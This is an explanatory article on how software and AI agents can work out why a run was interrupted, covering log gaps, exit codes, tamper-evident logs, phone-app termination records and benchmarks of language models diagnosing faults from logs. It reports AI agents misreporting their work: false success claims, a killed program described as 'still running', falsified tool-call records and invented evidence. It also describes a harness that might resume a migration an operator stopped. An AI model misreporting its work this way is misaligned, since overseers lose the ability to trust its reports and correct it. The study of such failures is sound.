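A gap in a log can mean that the program wasn't running, but gaps also arise while a program runs. Many programs collect entries in a memory buffer and write them out in batches, so a sudden end loses the entries still in the buffer. Organizations often forward entries to a central store through a series of other programs, any of which can fail. Log software also rotates files, starting a new one when the old one reaches a certain size or age and eventually deleting the oldest. Somebody may delete entries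 on purpose. The clock may also have jumped, so two entries written a minute apart have timestamps six hours apart.

Numbering the entries helps distinguish these cases. The table is for a harness that keeps its counter in a separate file that survives a restart.

| What made the gap | Numbers around it | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| The writer was not running | 412, then 413 | Heartbeats, which should also have stopped |
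| The process lost its buffer | Some missing after 412 | The exit code, for signs of an abrupt end |
| The log pipeline failed | Some missing, but only in the central store | The local file, which should be complete |
| Software rotated the log | Some missing from the current file | Older files, unless rotation has deleted them |
| Somebody deleted entries | Some missing after 412 | A copy on another machine |
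| The clock jumped | 412, then 413 | The monotonic clock, which should show no gap |

If entry 412 is followed by 413 six hours later, no numbered entries are missing. If it is followed by 431, 18 entries were lost or removed. In the migration, the monitor received the last heartbeat at 22:31, 17 minutes after entry 412. If the agent had been writing about one entry a minute, 18 missing entries would fit that interval well. If the next entry is 413, the agent probably spent those 17 minutes on something it would not log until it finished, such as a long export.

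Many programs choose the next log number at startup by adding one to the number of the last entry in the file, rather than keeping a separate counter. A harness that works this way would resume at 413 even after losing 18 entries, 413 to 430, and the numbering would look unbroken. A heartbeat that included the latest entry's number would reveal the loss, because the monitor would have a record that entry 430 existed.

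Missing entries can also indicate what failed. The operating system usually holds a program's log entry in memory for some seconds before writing it to disk. The entry still reaches the disk if only the program dies, but a power cut may erase it first. If the migration's harness hands over each entry immediately, killing the harness should not lose 18 of them. A power cut could, but three other agents on the same host never missed a heartbeat, so deletion or a fault in the log software becomes more likely.

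Logs that end at the same time suggest a shared cause. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an example. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts from an incident involving OpenAI's agents. Many of the agents in two batches cut off at the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators did not know why. The batches had started at different times, so a fixed time limit for each agent is a poor explanation. The cause could still be a shared fault or a decision to end the runs.

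### Partial records

A log entry can break off in the middle. If the partial entry begins with a timestamp of 22:31, that time is a better estimate of when the run ended than the time of entry 412, unless a full disk cut the entry short and the agent kept working without being able to log.

More often each entry is complete, but the log is missing an entry for the result of an action. For example, it may show that the agent began copying a table but not whether the copy finished. The process probably ended during the copy, but the copy may not have caused it to end. If copying tables takes up 80% of the agent's running time, about 80% of interruptions at random moments will happen during a copy. The agent should check the database to see how much of the table was copied.

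If the log records a request to terminate but not the closing of the harness's files, something probably cut an orderly exit short, as in PostgreSQL's interrupted shutdowns.

### What 137 and 143 mean

When a process ends, the program that started it can read its exit code, a number from 0 to 255. By convention, 0 means success. If a signal ended the process, Unix shells and most container software report 128 plus the signal number. SIGKILL is signal 9, so it gives 137. SIGTERM, a request to terminate that a program can handle, is signal 15 and gives 143.

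The kill signal behind exit code 137 may have come from the Linux kernel's out-of-memory killer, a supervising program that got no response to a request to exit, or a person, and the code does not show which. The kernel normally logs the name of any process that it kills for lack of memory, with a different message depending on whether the whole machine ran out or a container reached its own memory limit. However, an agent inside a container often cannot read the kernel's log.

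Code 143 looks more like a decision because somebody or something asked the process to exit in an orderly way, but many systems send that request automatically. Deployment tools send SIGTERM when they replace a program with a new version, and so do machines that are shutting down. Docker, a common container system, sends SIGTERM when a user stops a container, then SIGKILL if the process is still running after a set period, ten seconds by default. An operator who stops a harness in the normal way may therefore leave 137 instead of 143 if the harness is slow to exit.

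When one process sends another a SIGTERM, Linux can give the program that catches it the sender's process ID and user account. A harness that logged these could later show whether the signal came from a supervisor or an administrator's session. This would not work for SIGKILL, which no program can catch.

Exit codes are also easy to falsify. Any program can set its own exit code to 137, and a script that starts the harness may return its own code instead of the harness's. A program that catches SIGTERM and exits normally may return 0, so the absence of 143 does not rule out a request to stop.

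### How Scion labels a killed agent

Google Cloud's *Agent Lifecycle* documents Scion, a tool that runs agents in containers and records how each one ended. If an agent's process exits with a code other than 0, Scion moves the agent to the "error" phase, with a message such as "Agent crashed with exit code 137". A software fault, an out-of-memory kill and a SIGKILL all lead to this phase. Scion may therefore record a deliberate stop as a crash if an operator kills the agent by hand instead of using Scion's own commands.

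Scion is more precise about the endings it controls. If an agent reaches its limit on turns, model calls or running time, Scion records "limits_exceeded". Its `stop` and `suspend` commands both end the run and remove the container, but `stop` is for finished work and `suspend` is for work the user means to continue.

When Scion restarts an agent, it continues the earlier conversation after a suspension but begins a new one after a stop or a crash. An agent that still has its earlier conversation therefore has good evidence that it was suspended. The suspension may have been automatic, since Scion can suspend an agent that is still sending heartbeats but has shown no other activity for about ten minutes. Scion records the same phase whether it or a person suspended the agent, and the agent resumes automatically when somebody next sends it a message.

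A missing conversation is weaker evidence, because a suspended agent can also restart without its earlier conversation. On some platforms, including Kubernetes, the directory that holds the conversation may disappear with the container.

### Shutdown records that name someone

If the whole machine restarted, the operating system's log may be more informative than an exit code. For an orderly restart, Windows usually logs event 1074, which names the program that requested the restart, the user account it acted for and a reason. After a power failure, the events Windows logs at the next start show only that the previous shutdown was unexpected or unclean.

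Linux keeps a simpler list of boots and shutdowns, which doesn't name whoever requested them. If a boot has no shutdown record before it, the `last` command marks the sessions that were open as ended by a "crash". The label is the same for a power cut, a kernel fault or an administrator forcing the machine off. The administrator's name may be in another log, such as the record of commands run with special privileges or the cloud provider's record of who asked to stop the machine.

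Even when a log names an account, it may not show whether a person decided to interrupt the agent. Automatic updates often restart a machine under the system's own account, and a scheduled script may run for years under the account of an employee who has left. Some phones record in more detail why individual apps stopped. In the migration, the host seems to have stayed up all night, so there is probably no shutdown record for it, and the agent needs evidence about its own process.

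### Commands that end without notice

An agent can also be wrong about processes it started itself. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a program that logs its start, every signal it receives, its normal end, and a heartbeat every two seconds. The log gave the researchers a record of events that did not depend on the agent's account.

In one test, a sub-agent of Claude Code started the program in the harness's background mode. The program should have run for 150 seconds, but the harness killed it after two to six seconds, when the sub-agent returned, and did not notify the agent. When the sub-agent ran the program in the background through the shell instead, the program finished. In another test, Codex ran the program in the foreground without a user present. The program died after 10 to 14 of its 100 seconds, but Codex said the program was "still running".

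These tests show that when an agent resumes and finds an unfinished background job, the job could have died before the interruption, during normal operation. The interruption is still a reasonable guess, and the best way to check it is to look at the job's own timestamps. For example, a last heartbeat at 21:50 would rule out an interruption at 22:31 as the cause.

Harnesses also differ in what they do with a command that runs too long. Yang and colleagues compared eight of them on Linux:

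| Harness | Time limit for a command | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 120 seconds | The command moves to the background |
| Codex CLI | 10 seconds | The tool call returns |
| Gemini CLI | 300 seconds without activity | The harness sends SIGTERM |
| OpenCode | 120 seconds | The harness sends SIGTERM |
| mini-SWE-agent | 30 seconds | The harness sends SIGKILL |
| Goose, Aider and Terminus 2 | None | Does not apply |

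A command that received SIGKILL after 30 seconds most likely reached the time limit if it ran under mini-SWE-agent, but under OpenCode the signal would need another explanation. These limits apply to single commands, and the agent itself normally continues.

### When success is recorded and nothing happened

Exit code 0 can mislead an agent too. Yang and colleagues collected commands that normally prompt the user before they act, such as to confirm deleting a file. Most harnesses close a command's input when there is no terminal, so the command gets no answer and falls back on a default. The researchers ran each command three times and checked whether it had done what was requested. Of 156 commands run with closed input, 18 returned 0 without doing so. For example, Docker's command for removing unused data removed nothing. Another 12 acted without the confirmation they would normally request,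 including one that created a cryptographic key with an empty passphrase.

In one of their examples, a database migration script prompted for confirmation before a destructive step, found its input closed, dropped the database and returned 0. The agent then reported that the rows were still present. An agent resuming a migration therefore cannot treat a logged exit code of 0 as proof that a step worked, and needs to check the tables.

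The study also tested whether agents do better when they receive an explanation of the interruption. The researchers built a tool, also named Receipt, that detects when a command is waiting for an answer and interrupts it. In one condition, the agent received the output so far and a one-line notice of the interruption. In the other, it also received a report that named the program and its question. In each condition, five language models each attempted 15 tasks three times, for 225 runs. With the short notice, the agents completed the task in 162 runs and falsely claimed success in 20. With the full report, they completed it in 176 and falsely claimed success in 9.

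Part of that difference could have come from how the two versions connected the commands' output, but it was about the same when the researchers connected the output the same way in both. The evidence is still modest, because there were only 15 tasks and the 95% interval for the reduction in false claims ran from 0.4 to 11.1 percentage points. The models were also open ones with at most 72 billion parameters, and newer models might work out more for themselves. Still, the experiment tests fairly directly how much a record of the reason helps an agent.

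### Chained logs and evolving keys

Anyone who can edit an ordinary log can delete entries 413 to 430 and renumber the rest. Cryptographers have designed logs in which such changes are detectable. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described one of the best-known designs in 1998. Leaving out its encryption, the machine does three things when it writes entry 412:

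Y₄₁₂ = H(Y₄₁₁, entry 412)

Z₄₁₂ = MAC(A₄₁₂, Y₄₁₂)

A₄₁₃ = H(A₄₁₂)

H is a hash function, so Y₄₁₂ depends on the new entry and, through Y₄₁₁, on every earlier one. MAC is a checksum that only somebody with the secret key A₄₁₂ can calculate. The machine then hashes this key to get the next one, A₄₁₃, and erases the old one. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key, from which it can calculate all the others and check the whole log.

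An intruder who takes over the machine at this point finds only A₄₁₃. Reversing the hash function to get A₄₁₂ is impractical, so the intruder cannot rewrite entry 412 or any earlier entry undetected. This property is called forward security. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining it for a whole sequence of log entries. Bellare and Yee combined evolving keys with numbered entries. The technique has since reached everyday software, such as syslog-ng's *secure-logging* module for system logs.

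Entries written after the takeover lack this protection because the intruder then holds the current key. In a message quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey said more generally that the machine must be honest when it writes the log. That condition can fail without an outside intruder, since METR and Redwood Research found that agents had falsified some records of their own tool calls. A valid chain also doesn't make an entry's content true, or make it safe to obey instructions that somebody planted there.

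### Cutting off the end

A chain protects the middle of a log better than its end. If an intruder deletes the last entries, 413 to 430, the remaining log is still a valid chain that ends at 412. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and point out that it suits an intruder because the newest entries are most likely to record the break-in.

Schneier and Kelsey's design partly protects against truncation. When the logging machine closes a log normally, it writes a final entry and erases its key, so nobody can later shorten the log and add a convincing ending. But a log may also lack a final entry because the machine crashed, and the trusted machine has no record of how many entries there should have been. Ma and Tsudik note that the trusted machine could calculate this number if the logging machine wrote entries at a fixed rate, which most logging systems do not. An authenticated heartbeat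 containing the latest entry number would provide much the same information.

Ma and Tsudik's own remedy is to combine the checksums of all entries into one value and erase the individual checksums. If an intruder then removed the last 18 entries, the combined value would no longer match the log, and the intruder could not calculate the correct one. Hartung, Kaidel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical and Robust Secure Logging from Fault-Tolerant Sequential Aggregate Signatures*, describe resistance to truncation as a relatively recent feature that few schemes offered.

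An intruder may also delete the entries and then crash the machine. *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) showed that, with earlier forward-secure logs, nobody can tell this from a real crash, such as a power failure, which also destroys recent entries. In the paper's design, the machine encrypts each entry and writes it to a position in the file that looks random to an intruder. The intruder can still destroy entries but cannot pick out the latest. Someone with the original key can reconstruct the order afterwards. If the last entries are missing, the crash was probably real, but if the gaps are scattered randomly through the order, somebody probably removed the entries. Blass and Noubir's later design, in *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (2019), can recover the missing entries, up to a certain number, whether a crash or an intruder destroyed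 them.

A "real crash" in this comparison means only that nobody tampered with the log. An operator who cuts the power to stop the migration leaves the same pattern in the log as a power failure.

### Copies on other machines

Schneier and Kelsey accept that a simpler solution is better when the machine has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one. It can send each entry there as soon as it writes it, and a later intruder cannot reach the copy. But Ma and Tsudik point out that a machine that cannot reach the log server stores entries locally until it can, and those entries are exposed in the meantime. An intruder could cut the connection first to exploit this, so a remote copy that ends at 22:14 doesn't prove that the agent stopped writing then.

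The server that holds the log may be untrustworthy. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for this case. Each time the server adds an entry, it signs a short summary of the whole log so far, and outside auditors collect these summaries. The auditors can ask the server to prove that a newer summary contains everything in an older one. Proving that one entry is in a log of 80 million takes about 3 kilobytes, compared with as much as 800 megabytes for a simple hash chain. However, tampering goes unnoticed if no auditor checks.

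In this design, the log server can delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which would let an agent tell log rotation from tampering. An innocent snapshot restore is harder to tell from tampering. If somebody returns the server to its state at 22:14 and it continues from there, its new summaries will contradict those from 22:14 to 22:31, just as they would if the server had rewritten its history.

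For the migration agent, the best case would be a remote copy with valid checksums that runs unbroken to entry 430 at 22:31, and a supervisor's record of exit code 137. The agent could then trust that nobody had altered those entries since it wrote them, and recover the 17 minutes of work missing from its local log. It would also know that SIGKILL had probably ended its process, but not who or what had sent the signal.

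## Phone apps that infer why they were last closed

When iOS, the iPhone's operating system, forces an app to end, it sends the app SIGKILL. When the app next starts, it is in much the same position as the migration agent, because it has no record of why its last run ended. App developers have been inferring the cause from indirect evidence since at least 2015, and they have published some of their mistakes, which an agent could easily repeat.

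### Facebook's process of elimination

In 2015, as Facebook fixed bugs in its iPhone app, the measured crash rate fell, but users kept complaining in App Store reviews that the app crashed. Facebook's engineers suspected out-of-memory kills, in which iOS ends an app to reclaim memory. Such a kill looks like a crash to the user, because the app vanishes and the home screen appears. But most of the app's crashes came with a report that pointed to a line of code, whereas a memory kill left no report. iOS tries to warn an app that memory is running out, but it may kill the app before the warning arrives.

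Since the engineers could not observe these kills, they listed every reason they knew for the app to start up:

1. An upgrade replaced the app.
2. The app ended itself by calling exit or abort.
3. The app crashed.
4. The user closed the app by swiping it away.
5. The device restarted, perhaps to upgrade iOS.
6. The app ran out of memory.

They logged the first five, and when none of those explained a start, they counted it as an out-of-memory kill. The app also recorded when it moved to the background, so they could separate the kills a user would notice from those that happened in the background.

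In Facebook's one reported check on this method, devices with less memory had a higher rate of supposed memory kills, as expected if the labels are right. But the same pattern could appear even if many labels were wrong. Suppose that, in every 1,000 starts, phones with little memory have 10 real memory kills and phones with plenty have 2, and that the software also mislabels 8 upgrades as memory kills on each. It would report rates of 18 and 10. The phones with little memory would still have the higher rate, but four out of five reported memory kills on the other phones would be upgrades. Facebook's first list did leave out upgrades. Phones with less memory tend to be older and slower, so their users may have closed a frozen app more often, which could also produce the pattern.

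The repairs provide better evidence. Facebook's app displayed web pages with a component that used a lot of memory and often kept it after the user left the page. When the engineers switched to a newer component that does most of its work in a separate process, the number of supposed memory kills fell significantly. This drop would be hard to explain if most of the supposed kills had been unrecognized upgrades. After the engineers finished all the repairs, users also reported fewer crashes, and those reports did not depend on the elimination method.

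### Longer lists

*Building More Reliable Apps with Uber Engineering's Startup Reason Reporter* (Smith, 2017) describes a version of the method that Uber built for its own app and released to other developers. The software saves facts about each run, such as the app's version number and whether it was in the foreground. At the next start, it checks them against nine possible reasons in order. If none of the first eight fits, it defaults to the ninth, which is that the phone ran out of memory.

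Sentry, whose software reports errors in other companies' apps, uses a similar list, described in its *Watchdog Terminations for Apple*. The watchdog is the part of iOS that shuts down misbehaving apps, often for using too much memory.

| Possible explanation | Facebook | Smith (Uber) | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First start after installation | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| App upgrade | Listed, but not at first | Listed | Listed |
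| System upgrade | Part of device restart | Listed | Listed |
| Device restart | Listed | Listed | Not listed separately |
| Crash | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| The app called exit or abort | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| The user closed the app | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| A developer was debugging the app | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| The app ended in the background | A separate type of memory kill | A separate reason | Outside the method's scope |

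All three lists are for iOS apps, but no two match. If iOS closes a background app to free memory, Facebook's method counts a memory kill, Uber's attributes the closure to the app being in the background, and Sentry's reports nothing.

Another weakness of the lists is that they explain why the app started, not why it ended. Suppose iOS kills an app for lack of memory at 22:00 and installs an upgrade at 02:00. At the next start the version number has changed, so the software would record an upgrade and miss the memory kill. An agent could make the same mistake with a new version of its harness. In the migration, if a developer deployed a new version at 03:00, that may explain why the agent restarted, but the old process had probably ended at about 22:31.

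### When a person's decision looks like a memory fault

Smith warns that the method is only as accurate as its record of crashes, because any crash the app fails to capture ends up in the memory category. The same happens when the app fails to capture any other item on the list, including what the user did.

Sentry's software made this error. According to Sentry's *Troubleshooting for Apple*, versions before 7.11.0 might falsely report an out-of-memory crash when an app hung and the user closed it by hand. Normally, an app that a user closes shuts down in an orderly way, which Sentry's code can detect. A hung app presumably could not respond, so the code detected no sign of the user's action and attributed the closure to memory by elimination.

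Sentry now reports this case as a "fatal app hang", and version 9 of its software made the necessary tracking standard on iPhones. The label identifies the fault correctly, but Sentry also uses it when the system ends a frozen app, so it does not show whether a person was involved.

An ending can reach the wrong category in other ways. iOS ends some apps immediately for security reasons, and outside software such as Sentry's cannot report these cases. In the forum thread *iOS Out-of-memory reports*, a user who wanted Sentry to adopt elimination acknowledged that it might count a crash of iOS itself as a memory kill. If a developer switches off Sentry's crash recording, Sentry switches off the elimination method too, because otherwise every crash would look like a watchdog kill.

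Sentry and a competitor, Embrace, both eventually renamed the remainder. Sentry called it "Out of Memory" until version 8.0.0 and has called it "Watchdog Terminations" since, stating that "the only difference is the name". Embrace replaced "OOMs" (out-of-memory kills) with "Uncategorized Exits" and left the numbers on its customers' dashboards unchanged. It explained that it could not separate real memory kills from other exits, such as those of apps that took too long to launch, used too much processor time, tried to read forbidden data or had an expired certificate.

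Embrace's new name, "Uncategorized Exits", is better than "OOMs" because the method doesn't establish why the app closed. A developer who reads "OOMs" will look for a memory leak, which may not be the cause.

### What Android records

An app on a recent Android phone has much less to infer. Since Android 11, the operating system has recorded how an app's process ended, and the app can read this record when it next starts. Android Developers' *ApplicationExitInfo* lists 17 reason codes, including separate ones for a crash, a lack of memory, excessive use of resources, a change in the app's permissions and a request by the user. The record also includes the time the process ended, which avoids confusing why the app ended with why it started again.

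Even a reason record like this can merge different causes. The code for a user's request covers both pressing "Force stop" in the settings and swiping the app off the list of recent apps, and it does not show whether the user plans to open the app again. Before Android 14, the system used the same code when it ended an app to update it. An app that relied on the code would have mistaken an update for a user's decision, which is the reverse of Sentry's error.

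Memory kills can be ambiguous on Android as well. Some devices cannot report them separately and record only that the process received SIGKILL, which is no more informative than an exit code of 137 alone. An app can check whether its device has this limitation. If so, a recorded SIGKILL may be a memory kill; otherwise, the signal probably had another source. Android also has a code for an unknown reason, which Facebook's and Uber's lists lacked.

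### What Apple records

Apple's equivalent, MetricKit, was for years less useful for explaining a particular exit. Apple acknowledged in 2020 that before iOS 14, developers had a signal for only two of the most common reasons why apps ended in the background. The improvements it introduced that year included *MXForegroundExitData*, which contains separate counts of normal exits, abnormal exits, watchdog kills, kills for using too much memory and two kinds of crash.

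A total doesn't show why an app closed on a particular occasion. If an app closed three times yesterday and the report attributes one exit to memory, the app cannot tell which of the three it was. According to Apple's *MetricKit*, these reports arrive at most once a day. In *Requesting additional information with MXAppExitMetric payload*, a developer asked for timestamps to match exits with other events, and an Apple engineer told the developer to file a request.

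The counts also have no category for an app that its user closed. In *How to access MXBackgroundExitData*, a developer closed an app by hand and found that the count of normal exits stayed at zero. An Apple support engineer replied that this was definitely not a normal exit, but he wasn't sure how MetricKit classified it. Similarly, Apple's *Reducing terminations in your app* explains that when an app is slow to launch, many users quit before the watchdog's time limit, and Apple does not count those exits as timeouts.

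According to Apple's *Meet the new MetricKit* (2026), iOS 27 added a diagnostic report for an app that exceeded its memory limit, and a category on each crash report that shows how the system counted the event. An Apple engineer confirmed in *Request for updated documentation in MetricKit and StateReporting* that the memory report is for terminations caused by exceeding the limit.

That restriction matters because Apple distinguishes two kinds of memory kill. An app may hit a limit by trying to use more memory than the system can give it, or the system may end a well-behaved background app because another app needs the memory, which is closer to maintenance. The label "out of memory" can therefore be correct but cover two causes that call for different responses. An agent that exceeded its own memory cap may do so again at the same step, while one that was stopped to free memory for another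 job may have no trouble the second time.

Embrace now supplements its own method with Apple's reports. Embrace's *Watchdog Terminations* describes a display that groups terminations by Apple's codes, such as one for an operation that took too long and another for a phone that overheated. When Embrace has no description for a code, it shows the code itself. The times are approximate because Apple does not disclose exactly when each app ended.

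Official records can also be wrong. After iOS 26 came out, a developer noticed a sharp rise in abnormal exits. Apple replied in *Background abnormal exit on iOS 26* that a bug had previously caused the system to under-report terminations, and that the rise most likely came from fixing that bug.

### The missing error rate

None of these accounts from Facebook, Uber, Sentry and Embrace gives an error rate for elimination. On Android, a developer could measure it by comparing the method's answer for each exit with the system's code for that exit. That would be harder on iPhones, where for years MetricKit's only memory figures were totals, and some of Apple's counts were too low.

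The rate could be poor even if the method rarely misses anything, because when the cause of interest is rare, a few missed cases of a common cause can outnumber it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 exits include 600 in which the user closed the app and 20 real memory kills, and that the software recognizes 95% of the user closings and all exits from the remaining causes. It will miss 30 closings and count them with the 20 memory kills, so only 40% of the exits it labels as memory kills will be real ones.

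### Elimination by an agent

The migration agent's heartbeat records already make a host failure and a frozen process unlikely. Even if the agent also found no sign of a software fault or a kill command, it should treat the cause as unknown rather than conclude that the process ran out of memory.

For each cause, the agent should also distinguish between finding no trace and being unable to look for one. For example, a missing out-of-memory message counts against a memory kill only if the agent can read the kernel's log. Sentry's software failed to make this distinction. It treated a missing shutdown notice as evidence that the user had not closed the app, but a hung app could not have recorded one.

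Developers could test a harness's list before relying on it by crashing the harness, exhausting its memory, revoking its token and stopping it by hand, both while it is working normally and while it is hung. A mislabeled interruption would show a gap in the list or in the traces. These tests would not reveal causes that nobody had thought of, so the list still needs an "unknown" category.

It is harder for an agent than for a phone app to infer why it was interrupted. An app's exits mostly involve its own code, the operating system and one user. An agent can lose its process, access or budget because of an operator, an administrator, a cloud provider, a model provider or another agent, and many of these parties act on systems the agent cannot inspect. Facebook also needed only totals. A category in which 40% of the cases are real memory kills may still show that a new release leaks memory,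 but it is a bad basis for an agent's decision about one interruption. A user who reopens an app presumably wants to use it, whereas a supervising program may restart an agent that nobody wants to continue.

Phone developers also had little reason to worry about forgery. A method like Uber's, which tests explanations in order, is easy to exploit if it accepts the first that fits. Someone hiding a deliberate stop could change the saved version number, and the software would record an upgrade without testing the remaining explanations. An agent should therefore test every explanation even after one fits, and compare the time of each trace with when its run ended.

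The consequences of a mistake also differ. When Sentry's software misclassified a user's action as a memory fault, a developer got a misleading report. If a harness made the same error after an operator killed a hung agent, it might restart the agent with more memory and continue the migration that the operator had tried to stop.

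## How well language models diagnose causes from logs

Phone apps infer why they closed using rules that engineers wrote in advance. An agent can instead give its logs to a language model, usually the one it already runs on, and ask what happened. Researchers have tested how well models do this, mostly on failures in cloud services. The task, called root cause analysis, is to distinguish the fault that caused a failure from its symptoms. Even the best systems in these tests usually find the cause in fewer than half the cases.

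### The OpenRCA task

OpenRCA, a benchmark from 2025, contains 335 failures in three large business systems named Bank, Telecom and Market. Each system consists of many small programs that call one another over a network. For each failure, the model gets half an hour of data, which can include metrics (regular measurements such as processor load), traces (records of the calls between programs and how long each took) and logs.

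The question asks for one, two or all three of these elements:

- the time when the fault began
- the component where it began
- the reason, such as high processor load or lost network packets

A time counts as correct if it is within one minute of the true time. The component and the reason must match entries on fixed lists, and one wrong element makes the whole answer wrong. Market has 840 possible combinations (56 components and 15 reasons), and Bank has 112.

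When OpenRCA launched, the best model solved 11.3% of the cases. It used RCA-Agent, a program that lets the model write and run its own code to search the data. No model solved any case that asked for all three elements.

### Extracting the evidence first

In *EviRCA*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary code should search the measurements and the model should only interpret what the code finds. Their code works out what is normal for each metric over a whole day and picks out lasting deviations within the half hour. It summarizes each deviation on an "evidence card" listing the component, start time and possible reasons. If several programs on one machine slow down together, it adds a card for the machine. The model then chooses among the cards and can look up details with a few read-only tools.

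In one Telecom failure, the code produced six cards, covering two databases with brief spikes in connections soon after 04:00, two slow containers, and two machines with high processor load. The whole service did not degrade until 04:19, so the model ruled out the database spikes as too early. One container's processor load had risen at 04:19 while that of another container on the same machine stayed normal, so the model correctly blamed the container and not the machine. An agent can reason the same way by comparing its own heartbeats with those of other processes on its host.

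EviRCA solved 43.9% of the cases with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 40.6% with Qwen3.7-Plus, while RCA-Agent solved about 13% with the same two models. A third method gave the model a sample of the metrics that engineers had picked as most useful. It solved at most 15.2%, so knowing which metrics to look at was not enough to match EviRCA.

The choice of model also matters. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) ran RCA-Agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and their scores for the three systems work out to 74 of the 335 cases. They also cite RCAFlow, which turns troubleshooting documents into workflows for the model to follow.

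| Method | Model | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| RCA-Agent | Best model at launch | 11.3% |
| RCA-Agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13.1% |
| RCA-Agent | GPT-5.2 | 22% |
| RCAFlow | DeepSeek-V3 | 39% |
| EviRCA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.9% |

RCAFlow's score falls to about 12% without its troubleshooting knowledge, so an older model with good instructions can beat a newer one without them. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, lists only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 34.9%. That figure is hard to compare with the others because scores depend so much on the tools and evidence a model receives. The newest models may well do better than any in the table.

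### Learning from diagnosed failures

To test where useful knowledge might come from, Gopal and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 the correct answers to 70 cases from one installation of the Market system. The model identified which evidence pointed to each answer and turned its findings into 158 rules. One rule is to diagnose a disk-reading overload when disk reads suddenly jump to an extreme level, even if processor use is also abnormal.

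They then tested GPT-5.2 on 78 cases from a second installation. It solved 14% without the rules and 36% with them. When the model wrote rules from only the names of the faults and metrics, it solved 19%. The difference between 19% and 36% suggests that the model learns something from worked examples beyond its general knowledge, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

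Developers of a harness could do the same by interrupting an agent on purpose in known ways, keeping the traces each interruption leaves, and turning them into rules for the agent to consult. The rules would need updating when the harness changed, and rare causes would remain a problem. In the Market test, the three fault types with only one or two examples showed no improvement on the second installation.

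### Mistaking a symptom for the cause

Wang and colleagues traced the causes of EviRCA's wrong answers. Among failures with a single fault, the code had missed the true component in 22.5% of the wrong answers. In 35%, the model was shown the right component but chose another that the fault had affected more visibly. In 21% it chose the wrong reason, and in 14% it misread how the fault had spread.

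The migration agent could easily make the most common of these mistakes. When it resumes, the most noticeable thing it finds is that its write token is refused, but the interruption may have caused the refusal rather than resulted from it. This can happen when a restored checkpoint contains an outdated refresh token.

Gopal and Krishnan originally told the model to prefer the component whose anomaly began earliest, since a cause comes before its effects. When they deleted only that instruction, GPT-5.2 solved 19 of the 78 cases instead of 11, and its typical error in dating a fault fell from 700 seconds to 34. They ran this comparison once, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Their explanation is that the half hour often began while the system was still showing symptoms of the previous fault. An agent's log may have the same problem, because the first warning in it could be about something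 that has gone wrong every night for months.

### Anchoring, wrong order and unsupported links

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell et al., 2026) examined more closely how six open models, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, reason about faults. Each model was given a list of alerts and a map of the system, and asked for the three most likely causes. The study ran 48,000 trials using 152 faults from a system called MicroSS and 148 from another called Market. The best model included the right component and fault type among its three guesses in 36% of the MicroSS trials and 9% of the Market trials, compared with 6% and 0.4% for random guessing.

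The researchers sorted the reasoning errors into 16 kinds and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 transcripts. Transcripts contained about five kinds on average. The most common group, by average frequency, was invented evidence, conclusions drawn from too little evidence, events put in the wrong order and unsupported causal links. Two of the researchers checked 30 of GPT-5's assessments and found them reliable.

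The table shows how some of these errors might look in the database migration.

| Reasoning error | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Anchoring on one explanation | The agent finds the edited configuration file, decides that an operator halted the migration, and never checks the heartbeats |
| Events in the wrong order | The agent blames a token revoked at midnight for ending a process whose last heartbeat was at 22:31 |
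| Unsupported causal link | The agent assumes that the file edit at 22:20 ended the process because it came shortly before |
| Invented evidence | The agent reports an out-of-memory message that no log contains |
| Failure to revise a belief | The agent learns of the 22:31 heartbeat but still maintains that it crashed at 22:15 |

The share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower when a model anchored on one explanation, repeated itself without progress, picked its evidence arbitrarily or failed to revise a belief. These errors may not have caused the wrong answers, because a difficult case could produce both. Still, code could catch some of them with little computation. Riddell and colleagues recommend automatic checks on the order of events and on whether the evidence is sufficient. Such checks would help an agent because models use elapsed time poorly.

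Removing the alerts based on traces often improved the models' diagnoses, apparently because these alerts were numerous and drew attention away from rarer but more important signals. An agent that loads every available log into its prompt may therefore do worse than one that selects a few.

### Bad reasoning or ambiguous evidence

A model may misdiagnose a cause because it reasoned badly or because the evidence was not enough to identify the cause. Better reasoning can help an agent only with the first problem.

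Gopal and Krishnan tried to separate mistakes in reasoning from those caused by ambiguous data in 70 Market cases that GPT-5.2 had attempted without the extra rules. They gave the model the correct answer and had it look for evidence that led to it. They attributed the original mistake to reasoning if the model found such evidence, and to ambiguous data otherwise.

| Element | Correct | Reasoning error | Ambiguous data |
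|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Time | 31 | 38 | 1 |
| Reason | 16 | 46 | 8 |

By this count, reasoning caused 120 of the 130 mistakes. But Gopal and Krishnan acknowledge that a model that knows the answer can build a case for it even when the evidence alone would not have singled it out. The true share of ambiguous cases is therefore probably higher.

Wang and colleagues put more weight on ambiguity. Their two models both failed 81% to 87% of the cases that at least one of them failed, depending on the system. They conclude that most of the remaining mistakes involve choices that the evidence leaves open, such as whether a network was delaying packets or losing them. However, two models could also fail the same case because they share a weakness in reasoning. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran five models on all of OpenRCA and sorted the failures into 12 types. According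 to Gopal and Krishnan, the most common types persisted in both stronger and weaker models, and better prompts alone did not remove them. Either ambiguous evidence or a shared weakness in reasoning could explain this.

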